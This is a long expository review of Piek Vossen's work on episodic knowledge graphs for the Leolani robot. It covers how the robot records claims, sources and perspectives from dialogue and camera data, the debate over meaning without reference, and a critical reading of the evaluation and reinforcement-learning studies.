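# Piek Vossen on episodic knowledge graphs and referential grounding in human-robot dialogue

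## Why Vossen ties meaning to shared situations

Piek Vossen (born 1960) is a Dutch computational linguist at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. Since 2018 he and his students have built Leolani, a robot that stores what its sensors detect and what people tell it in an episodic knowledge graph. This graph is a growing network of statements that records an agent's experiences, each with its source, time and place. The project is based on the view that to understand what someone says, a listener must link the words to particular people, objects, places and events in a situation that speaker and listener share.

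Before working on robots, Vossen spent years on wordnets, databases that group words by meaning and link the groups to one another. In 2000 he founded the Global WordNet Association with Christiane Fellbaum of Princeton. He then turned to news with his European project NewsReader, which produced the "History Recorder", a program that reads each day's news and, according to VU Amsterdam's *prof. dr. PTJM Vossen*, records what happened, when and where, and who was involved. In 2013 the Dutch research council NWO awarded him the Spinoza Prize, which the trade magazine Computable described as the highest scientific distinction in the Netherlands, worth 2.5 million euros in research money to each winner. He spent the money on research he called "Understanding of Language by Machines – an escape from the world of language". In a November 2014 lecture, announced in Studium Generale Eindhoven's *Robot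 talk* (2014), he presented news-reading computers and talking robots together. The prize project later funded VU Amsterdam's *Make Robots Talk and Think*, which ran from 2020 through 2024. Both kinds of system have to work out who did what, but a news-reading program works from reports of past events elsewhere, while a robot is in the room with its speakers, who can point at things and correct it.

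### Words and individuals

*Leolani* (Vossen, Baez and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the robot, works through an example in which Lenka tells the robot "Bram is laughing". The software turns the sentence into triples, which are statements in three parts (subject, relation, object). One triple is "laugh, has actor, Bram", and another dates the laugh to 12 May 2018. "Bram" in the triple is an identifier, a unique address (URI) for one individual. The name is only a label attached to it, so two men called Bram would have two identifiers with the same label. Lenka's sentence is a mention, a stretch of speech or text that refers to an individual or expresses a claim. The robot stores its position, characters 0 to 16 of the first turn of the first conversation. Referential grounding links the mention to the individual it is about. It works for images too. If the face recognition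 software recognizes Bram in the camera picture, the robot links that observation to the same identifier, which connects the picture and the sentence to the same man.

A wordnet can record that a daughter is somebody's female child, but not whose daughter a speaker means in a particular conversation. Philosophers treat the question of whose daughter is meant as one of reference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) defines as a relation between representational tokens, such as names, and objects or properties.

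In a 2018 interview with Computable, Vossen used the name Ronaldo as an example. He said a computer will take it to mean the world-famous footballer, although an earlier well-known player used the same name. If you are talking about a friend called Ronaldo, you never make the link to the footballer. Systems of the time could not pick out the friend because they chose the statistically most likely reading. Vossen attributed this kind of distribution to the data about the world, not to the world itself. Today's language models handle this case easily if the text makes clear that Ronaldo is a friend. But from the text alone, neither a model nor a human reader can tell which of the world's many Ronaldos that friend is.

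People also use different words for the same thing. Vossen, Ilievski and Postma (2018) pointed out in *ReferenceNet* that the usual methods of comparing words look for words that can replace each other in similar sentences, but words that refer to the same event often cannot. These words appear in texts on the same topic but in different surroundings, and they may express different concepts, since each writer frames the event in a particular way (one reporter may write "murder" and another "tragedy"). Vossen and his colleagues tried to find mentions of the same event in 38 documents about gun violence, using the relations between words in WordNet, the English database on which other wordnets build. Precision was reasonable, but the methods missed many of the links that human annotators had made, because WordNet's hierarchy does not capture enough of the topical coherence and the differences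 in perspective, a problem that a better dictionary would only partly have solved.

Speakers also disagree about what is going on. In the *Leolani* example, Selene contradicts Lenka by saying, "No, Bram is not laughing." In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs to others. Vossen and colleagues start from the finding that children at some stage realize that other people's knowledge, beliefs and perceptions may be untrue or differ from their own. In Vossen's systems, the term means only a record of what each source holds, such as that Lenka affirmed that Bram was laughing and Selene denied it. This record is useful for tracking disagreement, but it is not evidence that the robot has the psychological ability.

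Common ground is the information that partners in a conversation share and can rely on when they refer to things. Vossen, Baez Santamaria and colleagues (2019) write in *A communicative robot to learn about us and the world* that robots and people have to build it "from shared experiences and knowledge". Vossen described to Computable how this might work with a coffee mug. The object recognition software labels somebody's mug as a mobile phone, and a person in the room corrects the label and says whose mug it is. At their next meeting, if all goes well, the robot recognizes the person and the situation and has a record of who owns the mug, so the words "my mug" are enough for it to identify which mug is meant.

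### Carl and Carla

In its description of the Spinoza project, Vossen's lab, CLTL, criticizes current approaches for treating language as a "closed-world of relations between words". Words are highly ambiguous and vague, but people do not notice this when they talk to each other in a social setting, presumably because the setting has already ruled out most of the other readings. A machine without access to the setting has to guess from frequency, as in the footballer example.

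*EMISSOR* (Báez Santamaría, Baier and colleagues, 2021) works through this in a short scenario. Vossen is one of the paper's six authors, and EMISSOR is a platform for recording conversations with images and sound.

The recognition software detects a face in a camera frame but finds no match, so the system creates a new identifier of the type "person" with no other information attached. The software then detects a second face and matches it to Carl, who is already in the graph. Somebody asks, "Do you know my daughter Carla?", and the voice also matches Carl's. The system links "my" to Carl's identifier, creates another identifier for "Carla", and adds a triple that makes her Carl's daughter. By reasoning about the context, the system may then connect Carla's identifier to the one for the first face and conclude that the face was hers.

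The word "may" is in the original, and it matters because Carl could be asking about a daughter who is at home while the stranger in the picture is a nurse. The inference is probably right, since people tend to introduce those standing next to them, but neither the picture nor the sentence includes that information. A system that guesses wrong will store whatever it learns about the nurse under Carla.

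In the second version of the scenario, Alice says, "That is Carl and his daughter Carla." From grammar alone, a listener can tell that "his" refers to Carl and that Carl is Carla's father. Báez Santamaría and colleagues say that a listener needs the earlier perceptions to resolve "his", which is true if resolving it means identifying the man and not just the name. "That" is harder because its dictionary meaning is little more than an instruction to attend to whatever the speaker is indicating, and the transcript doesn't show who that is. The robot can work it out from the camera data because it already knows that one of the two faces is Carl's, so the other is Carla's. If both faces had been new, the robot would have needed something more, perhaps a pointing hand or a guess from their apparent ages.

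Sight has the opposite weakness. A picture can show that two people look alike and that one is older, but not that the younger one is the man's daughter rather than a niece or a student. Being a daughter depends on birth or adoption and on what people count as family. In both versions, the robot learns that she is his daughter only because somebody says so. *EMISSOR* makes the general point that utterances tend to refer to things rather than describe them, while sounds and images carry little of the social, conceptual and cultural framing that words bring.

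This thought experiment with invented people measures nothing, but its narrow point doesn't require measurement. For some ordinary sentences, the words and the camera data each lack information that only the other can supply.

### A modest claim and a strong one

At the least, this implies that machines that work alongside people need to resolve references in a situation they share with those people. *EMISSOR* makes a similar claim, that collaboration requires "shared grounding and partially shared understanding of situations". The paper's second scenario, recorded on the robot itself, is set in a home for the elderly. Carl cannot find his pillbox. The robot's camera detects it under the table, the robot tells him, and Carl confirms that he has found it. For a moment the graph records both that Carl does not know where the box is and that the robot does. The robot's answer helps Carl only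 if the pillbox he is asking about is the one in the camera picture. The claim that machines need to resolve references in a shared situation is modest and hard to dispute, but it does not specify how they should do so, with a graph or with anything else.

The strong claim is that there is no meaning without such grounding, so a system that has only processed text produces meaningless strings of words. The example of Carl and Carla does not establish this. Someone who hears Alice over the telephone understands what she says, and can infer that Carl is older than Carla, without being able to pick out either of them.

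Vossen comes closest to the strong claim in an interview of 22 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT (de Jong, 2022, *Professor Piek Vossen*). He had called the program a kind of parrot, and de Jong asked whether that was because the words have no meaning. "Exactly", he answered, adding that such systems have no understanding of the world and that their text "represents nothing. It's not about anything." But the phrase about meaning is de Jong's, and Vossen was explaining what one kind of program lacks, so the interview does not show that he holds a thesis about meaning in general. He also told de Jong that a six-year-old child was smarter than ChatGPT. Later models have made that comparison of ability out of date, but better performance does not by itself settle whether their text is about anything.

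He was more exact in VU Amsterdam's podcast for university teachers, *Hoe werkt ChatGPT eigenlijk?* ("How does ChatGPT actually work?"). He conceded that machine learning analyzes text better than any grammar linguists have written, and said that classically trained linguists have to admit it. His objection was that a language model generalizes over all its training text and has no index of the facts. He said it generates whatever fits from a conceptual layer, which is how it can invent a plausible biography. In the terms of his own graph, the model has general knowledge of words but no identifiers. This objection concerns reference and memory. Vossen also grants the model something conceptual, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its words mean nothing.

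### Can text alone carry meaning?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) is the best-known defense of something close to the strong claim. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic forms and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on the forms cannot learn that relation. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, then cuts the line and poses as one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

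This argument has done badly as a prediction about performance, since current models give sensible practical advice about situations they have never been in. Its claim about meaning doesn't depend on that prediction, but it does depend on its definition of meaning, which Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) attack in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argue that a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, or how the concept behind it relates to other concepts. Reference cannot fully explain meaning, because some meaningful words refer to nothing, and two expressions can refer to the same thing but differ in meaning. On their account, a model whose internal states stand in roughly the right relations to one another has captured a good part of meaning, even if it has never encountered a referent. Vossen's own work on *ReferenceNet* gives some support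 to the premise that expressions with the same referent can differ in meaning, since it found that words for the same event can express different concepts. If meaning and reference can differ in this way, words may keep some of their meaning even when reference fails.

Piantadosi and Hill's account of meaning as conceptual role offers an answer to the strong claim that meaning requires reference. It does not explain how a listener identifies the woman in the room as the referent of "that", so it does not replace the more modest claim that interpreting such words depends on a shared situation.

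Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, go further and argue that the internal states of a language model can refer to things in the world. To refer to a thing, a state must carry information about it, and this must be the state's function, meaning that training kept the state because it carried that information. The first condition is easy to meet, because people who live in the world wrote the training text. For the second, Mollo and Millière point mainly to the later stage of training in which people judge the model's answers, since a judge who marks down false answers is selecting for states that track the facts. Vossen describes the same stage in the podcast and is less impressed, because the system learns to imitate the behavior people rank highly without knowing why one answer is better than another. On Mollo and Millière's theory, a system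 does not have to know why. A history of selection is enough, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood without knowing it. Anyone who thinks that reference requires a speaker who intends to refer will side with Vossen, and experiments on a model's output seem unlikely to settle the disagreement.

Even if Mollo and Millière are right, their argument works best for things that the training text discusses and that judges can check, such as Paris or the famous Ronaldo. Carla is not in any training text, so a model can refer to her only if something connects it to her during the conversation.

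Models that take images as well as text can now make that connection. Given the two camera pictures, Alice's sentence and which face is Carl's, such a model can work out which face is Carla's. Mollo and Millière hold that vision is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, since a system can learn which pictures go with which words without either having the function of tracking anything. Their point hardly matters for the practical task in *EMISSOR*, because the model identifies the right woman. But the model's success does weaken one possible argument for Vossen's design. In 2021, a machine that combined faces, voices and sentences needed separate recognition modules and a shared set of identifiers to combine their results. Today a single model can do much of this within one conversation. The harder test comes a week later, when Carla walks in alone and the robot must remember who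 she is, who said so, and whether anyone disagreed.

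## How the robot records what it saw and what it was told

If Carla comes back a week later, the robot can identify her only from what its software stored at the first meeting. In their 2019 paper, Vossen and colleagues show how the robot records one sentence in the graph. On 24 January 2019, in Armando's office, Tom tells Leolani that Karla lived in Paris. While he talks, the camera detects a chair, and the face recognition software recognizes a woman called Gabriela.

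### From sound to claim

Tom's sentence reaches the robot as sound. *A Modular Architecture for Creating Multimodal Agents* (Baier, Baez Santamaria and Vossen, 2022) describes a design in which one program finds the stretch of sound that is human speech and another transcribes it. Such a stretch is a segment, a part of a signal with a beginning and an end. In a camera picture, a segment is a box around a face or an object. A third program marks the mentions in the transcript, here "Karla" and "Paris", and a fourth uses names, context and earlier encounters to look for their identifiers in the graph. If it is unclear who or what a mention refers to, the robot can ask, for instance, "Which waiter?" If the graph has no match, the software can create a new identifier. Finally, another program extracts the triple "Karla, lived in, Paris" from the sentence.

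In the early versions, the extraction program used hand-written grammar rules, which the team chose for their transparency. *Knowledge-centered conversational agents with a drive to learn* (Báez Santamaría, 2024) lists five alternatives, including a hand-written grammar, a version of the language model BERT and a prompt for Llama 3. The choice affects how well the agent can reason over its graph, because the programs differ in how finely they divide a sentence and how meaningful the resulting relations are.

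The software stores Tom's triple as a claim rather than a fact. It puts the triple in a named graph, a container with its own address, so that other triples can refer to it. *Knowledge acquisition for dialogue agents using reinforcement learning on graph representations* (Baez Santamaria, Wang and Vossen, 2024) gives an example in which the triple "Diana, lives in, Paris" has an address. One further triple adds that she has lived there for five years, and others record that the source affirms the claim but is uncertain. Tom's mention, characters 0 to 25 of his utterance, points to the claim about Karla in the same way. Its source is Tom, and his perspective is that he affirms the claim, is certain of it and is surprised.

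If Karla herself later says that she lived in Paris, the software adds a second mention to the existing claim. In a conference talk, *Coaching Diabetes Patients by Conversational AI through Event-centric Knowledge Graphs*, Vossen (2026) showed one claim with seven mentions.

Baez Santamaria, Wang and Vossen divide the eKG into five parts. Tom's sentence involves all of them:

| Part | What it holds | In Tom's case |
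|---|---|---|
| Ontology | A general model of kinds of things and how they relate | People live in cities |
| Instances | Individuals | Karla, Paris, Gabriela, the chair |
| Claims | Triples that a source has put forward | Karla lived in Paris |
| Perspectives | Each source's stance on a claim | Tom affirms it, certain and surprised |
| Interactions | Who spoke, where and when | Tom, Armando's office, 24 January 2019 |

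The graph takes most of its vocabulary from two older models. The Simple Event Model (SEM) describes an event by its actors, place and time. GRaSP, short for Grounded Representation and Source Perspective, adds links from mentions to what they refer to, and records each mention's source and that source's perspective. With SEM alone, the graph could store that Bram was laughing, but not that Lenka said so and Selene denied it. In the 2018 example, Lenka then tells Selene, "Yes, you are right". The software adds Lenka's denial to the same claim and keeps her earlier confirmation, so the graph also records that she changed her mind.

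### Carl's pillbox

In the *EMISSOR* scenario about Carl's missing pillbox, which Báez Santamaría and colleagues recorded on the robot, each of the three turns adds to the graph. Carl's first remark adds an entry about the box's location, with negative polarity (which marks a denial) and Carl as the source. In the second turn, the software stores the camera's detection of the box under the table, with its coordinates in the picture, and the robot's sentence, with its position in the transcript. It links both to the box's identifier. Carl's confirmation adds a positive entry that he has the box.

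The earlier entries remain because the robot's memory keeps everything, as Baier and colleagues note. A database with a single field for the box's location could store only one of "unknown" and "under the table". The eKG can store both because each entry has a source and a time. Carl's entry records what Carl could report at that moment, and the robot's records what its camera detected. A query for the box's location at that moment returns an answer with Leolani as its source.

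### When a person contradicts the camera

The graph stores both what the robot perceives and what people tell it, but records them differently. In the 2022 design, a claim from object or face recognition has a sensor as its source, and its perspective can only be a degree of certainty. A speaker's claim can also include denial, sentiment or emotion. Camera data therefore can't contradict Carl the way Selene contradicted Lenka. If he insists that the box is on the table and the software detects nothing there, the graph contains only his claim.

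People can override the recognition software, though. In a sample dialogue that Vossen and colleagues published with the 2018 paper, the software labels an animal as a cat, and Leolani tells Bram that it has just seen one. Bram replies that it is a rabbit. The software relabels the stored image, and from then on the robot uses "rabbit" whenever it sees the animal, even if the recognition software scores "cat" higher. Selene later asks whether the robot has ever seen a cat, and it answers, "No I have never seen a cat."

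So Bram's word takes priority, and the robot's answer to Selene leaves out its own first impression. This made sense in 2018, when people were much better than the software at telling animals apart, but it fits poorly with a design meant to keep competing accounts side by side. In their introduction, Vossen and colleagues ask whether a robot should trust an injured child's judgment or its own perception. Under the rule used for the rabbit, the robot would trust the child.

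When two people disagree, the robot gives neither source priority. Lenka tells the robot that Bram likes romantic movies, then Bram arrives and says he likes science fiction movies. The robot says it is surprised and repeats both claims with their sources. Most listeners would take Bram's word on his own taste and see no conflict in liking both. The robot reports a conflict because its query returned two values where the software expected one.

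In 2019 the team added a trust score for each speaker, based on how much the person had talked with the robot, how much the robot had learned from them and how many conflicts they had caused. The robot still only reported conflicts. Vossen and colleagues left responding differently to trusted speakers and consulting outside sources for a later version. Counting conflicts has a drawback, since a person who corrects other people's mistakes will cause many conflicts.

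### Which chair, in which room

Face recognition can identify a particular person, but the object recognition software gives only a type, such as "chair". The first version of Leolani had one identifier for all chairs, so anything people said about one chair applied to every chair the robot had seen. Creating a new identifier for every detection would instead scatter what the robot learns about one chair across many identifiers. The 2019 version uses place and time to avoid both problems.

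When someone switches the robot on, the software creates a new context, an entry for the current situation with a date but no place yet. The robot scans its surroundings for people and objects and looks up its network address and geographical location. It compares these with earlier contexts, leaving out events and conversations because they do not last. If an earlier context overlaps enough, the robot assumes that it is back in the same place, and it can ask if it is uncertain. If nothing matches, it asks for the name of the new place.

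In the paper's example, the robot first meets Tom and Gabriela in Armando's office, with two chairs and two laptops. On another day it finds Tom, Karla, two chairs and two laptops. It concludes that it is in the office again and that the chairs and laptops are the same ones. On a third occasion it finds Tom, one chair and a potted plant, which is not enough to identify the place, so it asks where it is.

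Once the robot has identified where it is, it treats any missing objects as absent but still existing, and gives new identifiers to any objects it did not expect. Objects in a new place count as new unless someone says otherwise. If Tom says that a chair in one room is his and that a chair in another room is too, the software treats this as a weak conflict, and the robot may ask, "is this the same chair?" If someone else claims the chair in the other room, there is no conflict, because the graph already has two chairs and they can have different owners.

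This works as long as things stay where they are. If Tom carries his laptop to a new meeting room, the robot gives it a second identifier. In a home for the elderly, where many rooms have the same bed, table and chair, the robot could mistake a neighbor's room for Carl's and the neighbor's pillbox for his. Because the software matches objects by type and number, it has no good way to tell which of the two chairs in Armando's office is Tom's. Vossen and colleagues planned to use properties such as color to tell such objects apart.

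### What prompts a question

Each new claim triggers a series of ready-made queries over the graph. In Leolani, a thought is a pattern that one of these queries finds. *Evaluating Agent Interactions Through Episodic Knowledge Graphs* (2022) links each type of thought to a drive, a broader goal such as making the robot's knowledge more correct or complete, or improving the robot's relationship with the person it is talking to.

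Suppose someone says Karla lives in Paris after someone else has denied it. The robot detects this kind of conflict by querying for a claim with one mention that affirms it and another that denies it. It can then respond, "You say that Karla lives in Paris, but I have heard she does not". This serves the drive for correctness.

The robot can ask about gaps in its graph, which serves its drive for completeness. For example, the ontology states that people are born in countries, but the graph contains Karla as a person with no country of birth, so the robot can ask, "Which country was Karla born in?" Báez Santamaría calls the underlying principle an open-world assumption, under which anything nobody has stated counts as unknown rather than false.

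The claims that Karla was born in France and that she was born in Japan also conflict, but only because the ontology allows a person only one country of birth. The graph can store both claims, as it did with the two claims about Bram's taste in movies, and the robot can ask about them.

Every answer can reveal new gaps in the robot's knowledge, and Vossen and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that it might go on asking questions forever. They made it choose at random when there were too many candidates, and approximated relevance by favoring information that was recent or related to the speaker. Baez Santamaria and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to train the robot to choose. By the time of the 2019 paper, the robot had gathered 296 statements from 164 conversations with 26 people. The conversations were system tests, and the team had not evaluated their quality.

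### The event bus and the language models

Baier, Báez Santamaría and Vossen (2025) describe the platform more fully in *A modular architecture for creating multimodal embodied agents*. They ask how to balance flexibility, which lets an agent respond fluently in any context, with control, which keeps its responses transparent and faithful to explicit goals and principles. For flexibility, the platform uses an event bus, a shared channel where programs post their results in chronological order, each under a topic. Each program reads only the topics it can process, so a developer can replace the speech recognizer without rewriting the program that reads its transcripts. For control, the platform uses intents, higher-level goals that govern which sequences of steps the agent carries out. The graph serves as long-term memory and connects one interaction to the next.

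The 2022 version already had intents for greeting people, answering "what do you see" and saying goodbye. The agent uses another intent to ask people for permission to keep their data. If they refuse, it deletes the recording and the graph data after the interaction. This is the only exception to its unlimited memory.

The platform used language models as replaceable components. In 2022, one intent passed the user's words to Blenderbot, a language model for open-ended chat, while another ran the graph-based Leolani. In his 2026 talk, Vossen described using language models and rules together to build timelines from conversations between diabetes patients and a lifestyle coach. The language models extract the activities and assign types to them. Rules and reasoning then identify the individual events and enter them into the graph.

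This division fits Vossen's objection in the podcast that language models have no index of the facts. It leaves the identification step as the weak point. Vossen's baseline treats each mention as a separate event on the date of the conversation, so "cycling" and a later "it" can be recorded as two bicycle rides.

The 2022 paper contains no evaluation. In it, Baier and colleagues described the platform as a laboratory for comparing agents through their recordings and graphs, and conceded that the existing agents were far from able to deal with all facets of human interaction. The 2025 article also presents the recordings as a way to compare agents.

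### Is a record of sources a theory of mind?

Attributing beliefs to people requires more than storing who said what. In the classic psychological test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it while he is away. Children who understand that he has a false belief say he will look in the cupboard.

In a false-belief test for Leolani, Carl might leave his pillbox on the table and go out, and a nurse might then put it in a drawer. If the camera detects the pillbox in both places, the graph has two detections at different times but no claim by Carl, because he has said nothing. To predict that he will look on the table, the robot would have to work out his belief from what he saw and what he missed. The graph could hold much of the necessary evidence, such as who was in the room and when, but in the 2018 and 2022 designs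 a person's perspective comes from what that person says. Vossen and colleagues took as their starting point the earlier robots of Brian Scassellati, who had begun with perception instead and worked on detecting where people were looking.

People also say things they don't believe, as jokes or out of politeness. The robot's own beliefs are rudimentary. In one of the 2018 dialogues, Bram asks whether it believes what Lenka said about being from Serbia. The robot says, "I believe her," but only because the software finds no uncertainty or denial in the record. In 2019 Vossen and colleagues still left it to future work for the robot to form its own judgment from the evidence it had gathered.

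### Would a looser memory do as well?

A current language model could record sources without a graph by keeping notes in ordinary sentences. The note "24 January 2019, Armando's office: Tom was surprised that Karla had lived in Paris" contains most of what the table above spreads over five parts of the graph.

Walker, Ultes and Lison (2023) combined a graph with a language model in *A Graph-to-Text Approach to Knowledge-Grounded Response Generation in Human–Robot Interaction*. Their robot also has a growing graph of places, objects and utterances. Software follows paths through the graph, turns them into plain English and puts the result into the prompt of a language model, which writes the reply. The researchers tuned the conversion on a small set of conversations in which a person secretly controlled the robot. In the main experiment, participants toured an office with the robot and then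 asked it what it had observed. They rated its answers as more factual when the prompt contained plain English descriptions than when it listed triples.

The experiment suggests that triples are a poor way to present a graph's contents to a language model, at least to the GPT-4 and LLaMA models in the study. It does not show that a robot can do without a graph, because both versions of the system had one. It also addresses a different problem from Vossen's. Walker and colleagues define factuality by what is true in the physical environment, which someone can check. In Armando's office, the robot cannot check where Karla used to live and has to rely on what people tell it.

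Newer systems handle place more directly than by matching chairs and laptops. *eMEM* (2026) describes a memory for embodied agents that combines space and time, and argues that existing long-term stores for language-model agents can't natively handle coordinates or questions such as "what objects are near the charging station?" It also criticizes most robot-built maps for covering only the current state of the surroundings and not how they change. Báez Santamaría and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that *EMISSOR* did not yet anchor its recordings in space. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) object that most existing methods use only information from the current episode, though real robots should draw on earlier ones. The need for a lasting memory was one reason for building Leolani, but it no longer sets Vossen's work apart.

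Baier and colleagues' case for explanation and control remains. With an eKG, a care worker could retrieve every claim about Carl's pills, see who or what made each one, and trace it to the original words or part of the picture. A language model that keeps its own notes may merge two accounts or omit a name when it summarizes, and may not retrieve the right note when it answers.

However, the graph's explanations cover only what happens after extraction. If the Llama 3 prompt produces an incorrect claim from what Carl said, the graph will still record it with the correct speaker and date. Someone would have to follow the link to his original words to catch the error.

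A fair comparison would test both kinds of memory on the same weeks of conversation, including corrections and contradictions, to see whether each robot could still tell who had said what. Until someone runs that test, the choice depends on how serious a mistake would be. A page of notes is probably enough for Bram's taste in movies, but the stricter record is worth the extra work if a nurse needs to know whether the report that Carl took his pills came from the camera, from Carl or from his neighbor.

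## What graphs built from conversations have shown

Vossen and his students have tested their graphs on smaller problems than handling weeks of conversation with corrections and contradictions. One study used the graph to grade the conversation that produced it.

### Grading a conversation by its graph

Researchers usually evaluate a chatbot by asking people to rate it, which is slow, or by comparing each of its replies with what a person said at the same point, which penalizes original or personal replies. In *Evaluating Agent Interactions Through Episodic Knowledge Graphs*, Báez Santamaría, Vossen and Baier proposed measuring the eKG instead, on the theory that an effective conversation produces a rich graph. They tried 62 measures and kept 24, since many of the others overlapped.

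They applied these to nine sets of dialogue. In six, students introduced themselves to Leolani. The other three paired the language model Blenderbot with Leolani, Blenderbot with Eliza (a 1966 program that imitates a therapist), and Monica with Chandler, two characters in the television comedy *Friends*.

| Partners | Turns | Claims | Claims per 100 turns | Extraction program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
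| Students and Leolani (six conversations) | 45 to 83 | 14 to 27 | 25 to 38 | Grammar rules |
| Blenderbot and Leolani | 298 | 6 | 2 | Grammar rules and a parser |
| Blenderbot and Eliza | 207 | 24 | 12 | Grammar rules and a parser |
| Monica and Chandler | 243 | 109 | 45 | A general-purpose extractor from Stanford |

The researchers told the students in advance which kinds of sentences the robot could parse, and they expect conversations to be more cumbersome without such help. Even with it, the conversations did not go smoothly. At one point the robot asked, "Has thomas experience touch?" and the student replied, "I have experience touch", which is awkward English but suits the robot's grammar. The students then scored the robot's replies from 1 to 5, giving a mean overall rating of 2.73. Of the eight more specific qualities they scored, only understandability and fluency averaged above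 3, and interest had the lowest average, at 2.28.

The two graph measures that matched these ratings best were sparseness and average degree. Both depend on the number of nodes in the graph (V) and the number of links between them (E). Average degree is 2E/V, the mean number of links per node. Sparseness, as Baez Santamaria and colleagues defined it in 2024, is E/V², so despite the name, a high value means a densely linked graph. A graph with 10 nodes and 20 links has an average degree of 4 and a sparseness of 0.2. If the conversation doubles the number of nodes and links, the average degree is still 4 but sparseness drops to 0.1.

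Sparseness had a correlation of 0.194 with the overall rating, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. USR, an automatic measure that uses a language model to score how well each reply fits the preceding text, had a correlation of 0.088. One of the two graph measures also did better than USR on five of the eight specific qualities. But all these correlations are weak. If they are ordinary linear correlations, sparseness accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in the overall rating, so the researchers' concluding remark that the two "highly correlate" is wrong.

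The comparison also favors the graph measures because the researchers singled out sparseness and average degree for having the highest correlations of the 24. With ratings from only six conversations, the best of 24 measures will often correlate more strongly than a single rival measure by chance. The researchers also describe ratings as rising when sparseness fell, but a positive correlation means that ratings rose with sparseness.

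These measures may have had little to do with what the students said. Their conversations produced 81,631 triples but only 119 claims. Most of the rest must be ontology and records of who said what and where, so a measure of the whole graph mostly reflects that material. Some of the content was also wrong. The students' graphs include entities labeled "my", "yes-candy" and "great-that-i", which don't refer to any person or thing, whereas in the *EMISSOR* scenario the system links Carl's word "my" to Carl.

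Some rows of the table are also hard to compare. Báez Santamaría argued in 2024 that an extraction program's biases hardly affect comparisons, since the same biases are present in every graph. That holds for the six student conversations, but Monica and Chandler's 109 claims came from a different program, which extracts no perspectives. Professional scriptwriters may well produce more claims per turn than students talking to a robot, but the table cannot show whether a difference comes from the writing or the software.

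The most convincing result is about repetition. Blenderbot got stuck telling Leolani that it had a dog, and the ratio of mentions to claims climbed steeply. A method that scores replies one at a time could miss this fault, because "I have a dog" is a perfectly good reply the first time. (A program that counts repeated sentences would catch it as well, without a graph.)

The study did not test how the eKG handles contradictions, because the students' short conversations produced no conflicting information.

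### Learning which thought to voice

Baez Santamaria and colleagues used reinforcement learning to replace Leolani's random choice among thoughts. In this method, a program tries out actions and gradually learns to choose those that bring more reward.

The agent chooses which thought to voice (the action) based on its current eKG (the state), which the software reduces to individuals, claims and perspectives. The software first selects one of eight types of thought, such as a gap or a conflict, then scores the available thoughts of that type by the kinds of things they involve, such as people or cities. What the agent learns from asking about Diana and Paris can therefore carry over to Karla and Amsterdam.

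Baez Santamaria and colleagues trained eight agents, each rewarded according to a different measure of the graph, calculated before and after the user's answer. The agent rewarded for the total number of triples should have learned to ask whatever makes the graph grow.

The printed formula would train that agent to do the opposite. It divides the old value by the new one and subtracts 1. If the graph grows from 100 triples to 110, the reward is 100/110 − 1, or about −0.09, a penalty for learning something. Elsewhere, the paper treats growth as progress, so the fraction is probably inverted only in the printed formula. The results don't show which version the experiment used. The agent whose goal was average degree finished with the lowest average degree of the five agents in the final comparison, which fits the printed formula, but the agent whose goal was total triples had the second-highest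 total.

The agents questioned simulated users instead of people. These users were databases of facts about characters in the Harry Potter books, and they exchanged triples with the agents rather than natural language. When a database had no answer, it returned a random fact. Training lasted eight conversations of 20 turns, and the researchers repeated it three times for each setting.

Leaving out language let them study the choice of thought by itself, which is reasonable for a proof of concept, but it also removed the step that had put "yes-candy" into the students' graphs. Vossen, Báez Santamaría and colleagues point out in *Extracting Triples from Dialogues for Conversational Social Agents* that work on triple extraction has mostly used Wikipedia for training and testing, and that social conversation is a very different genre. The learned choices should not be expected to stay the same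 with real speech.

Five of the eight goals led to stable learning. The agent whose goal was average degree tended to bring up facts it already had, ask for the user's opinion, and then judge whether the user was trustworthy. The agent whose goal was average population (the number of individuals per type) asked more about what it did not know and avoided judging the user. It also lost more reward when the researchers gave the simulated users gaps and errors, because more of its questions went unanswered.

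The three goals that did not lead to stable learning were all ratios: completeness (claims to triples), diversity (perspectives to claims) and correctness (conflicts to claims). This is the most damaging result for Vossen's larger project, because these are the goals that use what is special about an eKG. Perspectives and conflicts exist only in a graph that records sources, whereas average degree can be calculated for any graph. The correctness ratio is a doubtful target anyway, since a graph may contain no conflicts simply because the agent has talked to only one person.

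The five successful agents ended up with similar graphs. After a ten-turn test conversation, the graphs held between 4,076 and 4,222 triples, a difference of less than 4 percent. Baez Santamaria and colleagues see three distinct profiles of knowledge in the results, but every other measure ranks the agents in either the same order as total triples or the exact reverse. We would expect this if the agents differed mainly in how much their graphs had grown.

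Báez Santamaría's PhD thesis followed on 3 October 2025. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *Supervised PhD Theses* lists it under the same title as the 2024 proposal. The thesis appears to keep the earlier cycle of updating the graph, finding thoughts and voicing one, since Vossen's 2026 talk cites it for those steps. The proposal's three applications were diabetes care, personal diaries and replies to hate speech. In his public work since then, Vossen has developed the diabetes application furthest.

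### What to keep when memory is short

*A Machine with Short-Term, Episodic, and Semantic Memory Systems* (Kim, Cochez and colleagues, including Vossen, 2022) studies an agent that, unlike Leolani, has to discard some of its memories. In its simulation, the Room, 64 people keep moving their belongings among 28 places according to personal routines. The agent observes one person at a time and answers 128 questions, such as where Bob's laptop is.

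For each observation, the agent can store an episodic memory (Bob's laptop was on the desk at step 42), store a semantic memory (laptops are usually on desks), or forget the observation. It learned which to choose through reinforcement learning. With room for 32 memories, it answered 109 questions correctly on average, and 116 if it started with general knowledge about where things belong. Agents with only one kind of memory answered about 91 correctly.

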